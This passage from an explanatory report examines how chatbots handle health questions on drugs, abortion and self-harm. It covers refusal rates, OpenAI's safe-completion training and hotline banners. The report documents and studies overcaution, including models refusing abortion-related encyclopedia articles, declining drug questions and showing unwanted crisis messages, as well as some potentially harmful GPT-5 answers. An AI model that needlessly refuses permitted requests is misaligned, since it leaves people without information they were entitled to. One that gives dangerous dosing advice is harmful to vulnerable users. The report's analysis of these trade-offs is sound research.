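Most of the 11 models answered nearly everything, but Gemma gave a valid answer to only a third of the questions that needed a number, such as an amount or a time. Adding reliable sources made Gemma and Qwen answer far less often, possibly because the added drug-related language triggered their safety training. But some of the missing answers may not be refusals, because an answer counted as valid only if it followed the required format.

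GPT-4.1 answered every yes-or-no safety question, but only 88% of its answers were correct. Adding the sources raised that to 93%. A harm reduction service therefore needs to measure both refusals and accuracy, because someone may act on a confident wrong answer about mixing drugs.

### Abortion and changing rules

How a model treats a subject can change without warning. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, regularly asked models to repeat Wikipedia articles on 421 social topics. In early September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles about abortion rose from zero to 20%. It began refusing "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", citing dangerous procedural details and medical instructions or doses. About a week later, GPT-4.1's rate reached 30%.

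The researchers then ran several articles through GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated article about skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that article in the regular monitoring. Testing a borderline request only once may therefore give a misleading result.

Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication the same week as GPT-5's change. OpenAI had announced no policy change, and Dai and colleagues could only speculate about a connection. Repeating an encyclopedia article is also different from answering a patient, so ChatGPT would not necessarily have refused a woman's questions about abortion at these rates.

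Such changes matter because some people rely on chatbots for this information. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), participants often made health decisions based only on what a chatbot told them. The researchers also found it unclear how companies' rules on illegal content apply to abortion where it is a crime.

### Giving part of the answer

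OpenAI's main alternative to refusal is the safe completion, which gives as much help as the safety rules allow. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how the company trained GPT-5 to choose between three kinds of reply:

- a full answer, if the request is harmless
- a general answer without risky details, if the rules restrict the subject but don't forbid it
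- a refusal with a short reason and safer alternatives, if even part of an answer would be unsafe

During training, each reply gets a reward equal to its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both scored from 0 to 1. Suppose someone asks how far they can raise their dose of a sleeping tablet. To use invented scores, a reply that names a dangerous dose might get 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.10. A bare refusal might get 0.1 and 1.0, for the same reward. A reply that explains the danger, lists the signs that need urgent care and suggests what to ask a pharmacist might get 0.7 and 1.0, for a reward of 0.70. Training therefore makes the model more likely to give the last kind of reply.

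OpenAI tested safe-completion training against refusal training on two otherwise identical versions of a model. Human reviewers compared the two versions' replies to prompts drawn from a set of 2,000 about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other reply more helpful in 30%. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe replies.

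This is good evidence that refusing more doesn't always make a model safer. But Yuan and colleagues all worked for OpenAI, and the topics they list for their tests don't include medical advice or self-harm. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a health benchmark that measures both over-refusal and the quality of partial answers to borderline questions.

Results on self-harm, eating disorders and drug use are less encouraging. In *Beyond Simulations*, about a fifth of GPT-5's answers to such requests were potentially harmful before the user stated any purpose, rising to 31% for drug use. The prompts came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had used them to test safe completions. The results show that safe completions still leave potentially harmful answers for an output check to catch. The test didn't include a version of GPT-5 trained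 to refuse for comparison, so it can't show whether safe completions made these results better or worse.

### Asking a question or adding a banner

A clarifying question suits cases where one missing fact decides the answer. Asking a parent how old a constipated child is, for example, adds one message to the conversation, which burdens the parent much less than a refusal would. Under the cost rule, the chatbot can therefore ask at a lower p than it would need to stop the session.

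Evidence on how well such questions work is scarce. Ash asked what had prompted the user's question, but the test ended before the user could reply. Some people may explain themselves and get better help, while others may leave. When someone asks for a harmless fact, the chatbot can avoid this risk by answering first and then asking. The nursing student would get the suicide rates, and someone with a personal reason for asking would still be invited to talk about it.

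The product can also answer normally and show a banner beside the reply, as Ash and Claude do. The student loses only a little screen space, and someone in danger still sees a helpline. The audit of Ash did not measure how people who were not at risk reacted to the banners.

Unnecessary hotline messages can upset users. In *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user complains that these messages interrupt conversations about their own past and make them more distressed and angry. A single complaint doesn't show how common the problem is. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) helps explain such reactions. People who sought mental health support from chatbots experienced a refusal as a break in a relationship that the chatbot's warm tone had encouraged. The researchers recommend explaining a chatbot's limits before users become attached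 to it, and keeping the tone of a refusal consistent with the rest of the conversation.

A fifth misplaced banner is probably more irritating than the first, and Claude's two-hour gap between banners limits the repetition. The forum user also suggests an option to turn hotline messages off and a way to report mistakes. An off switch would remove the messages for good, even if the person later needed them. A report button would keep them in place and let the company see which harmless conversations its classifier flags.
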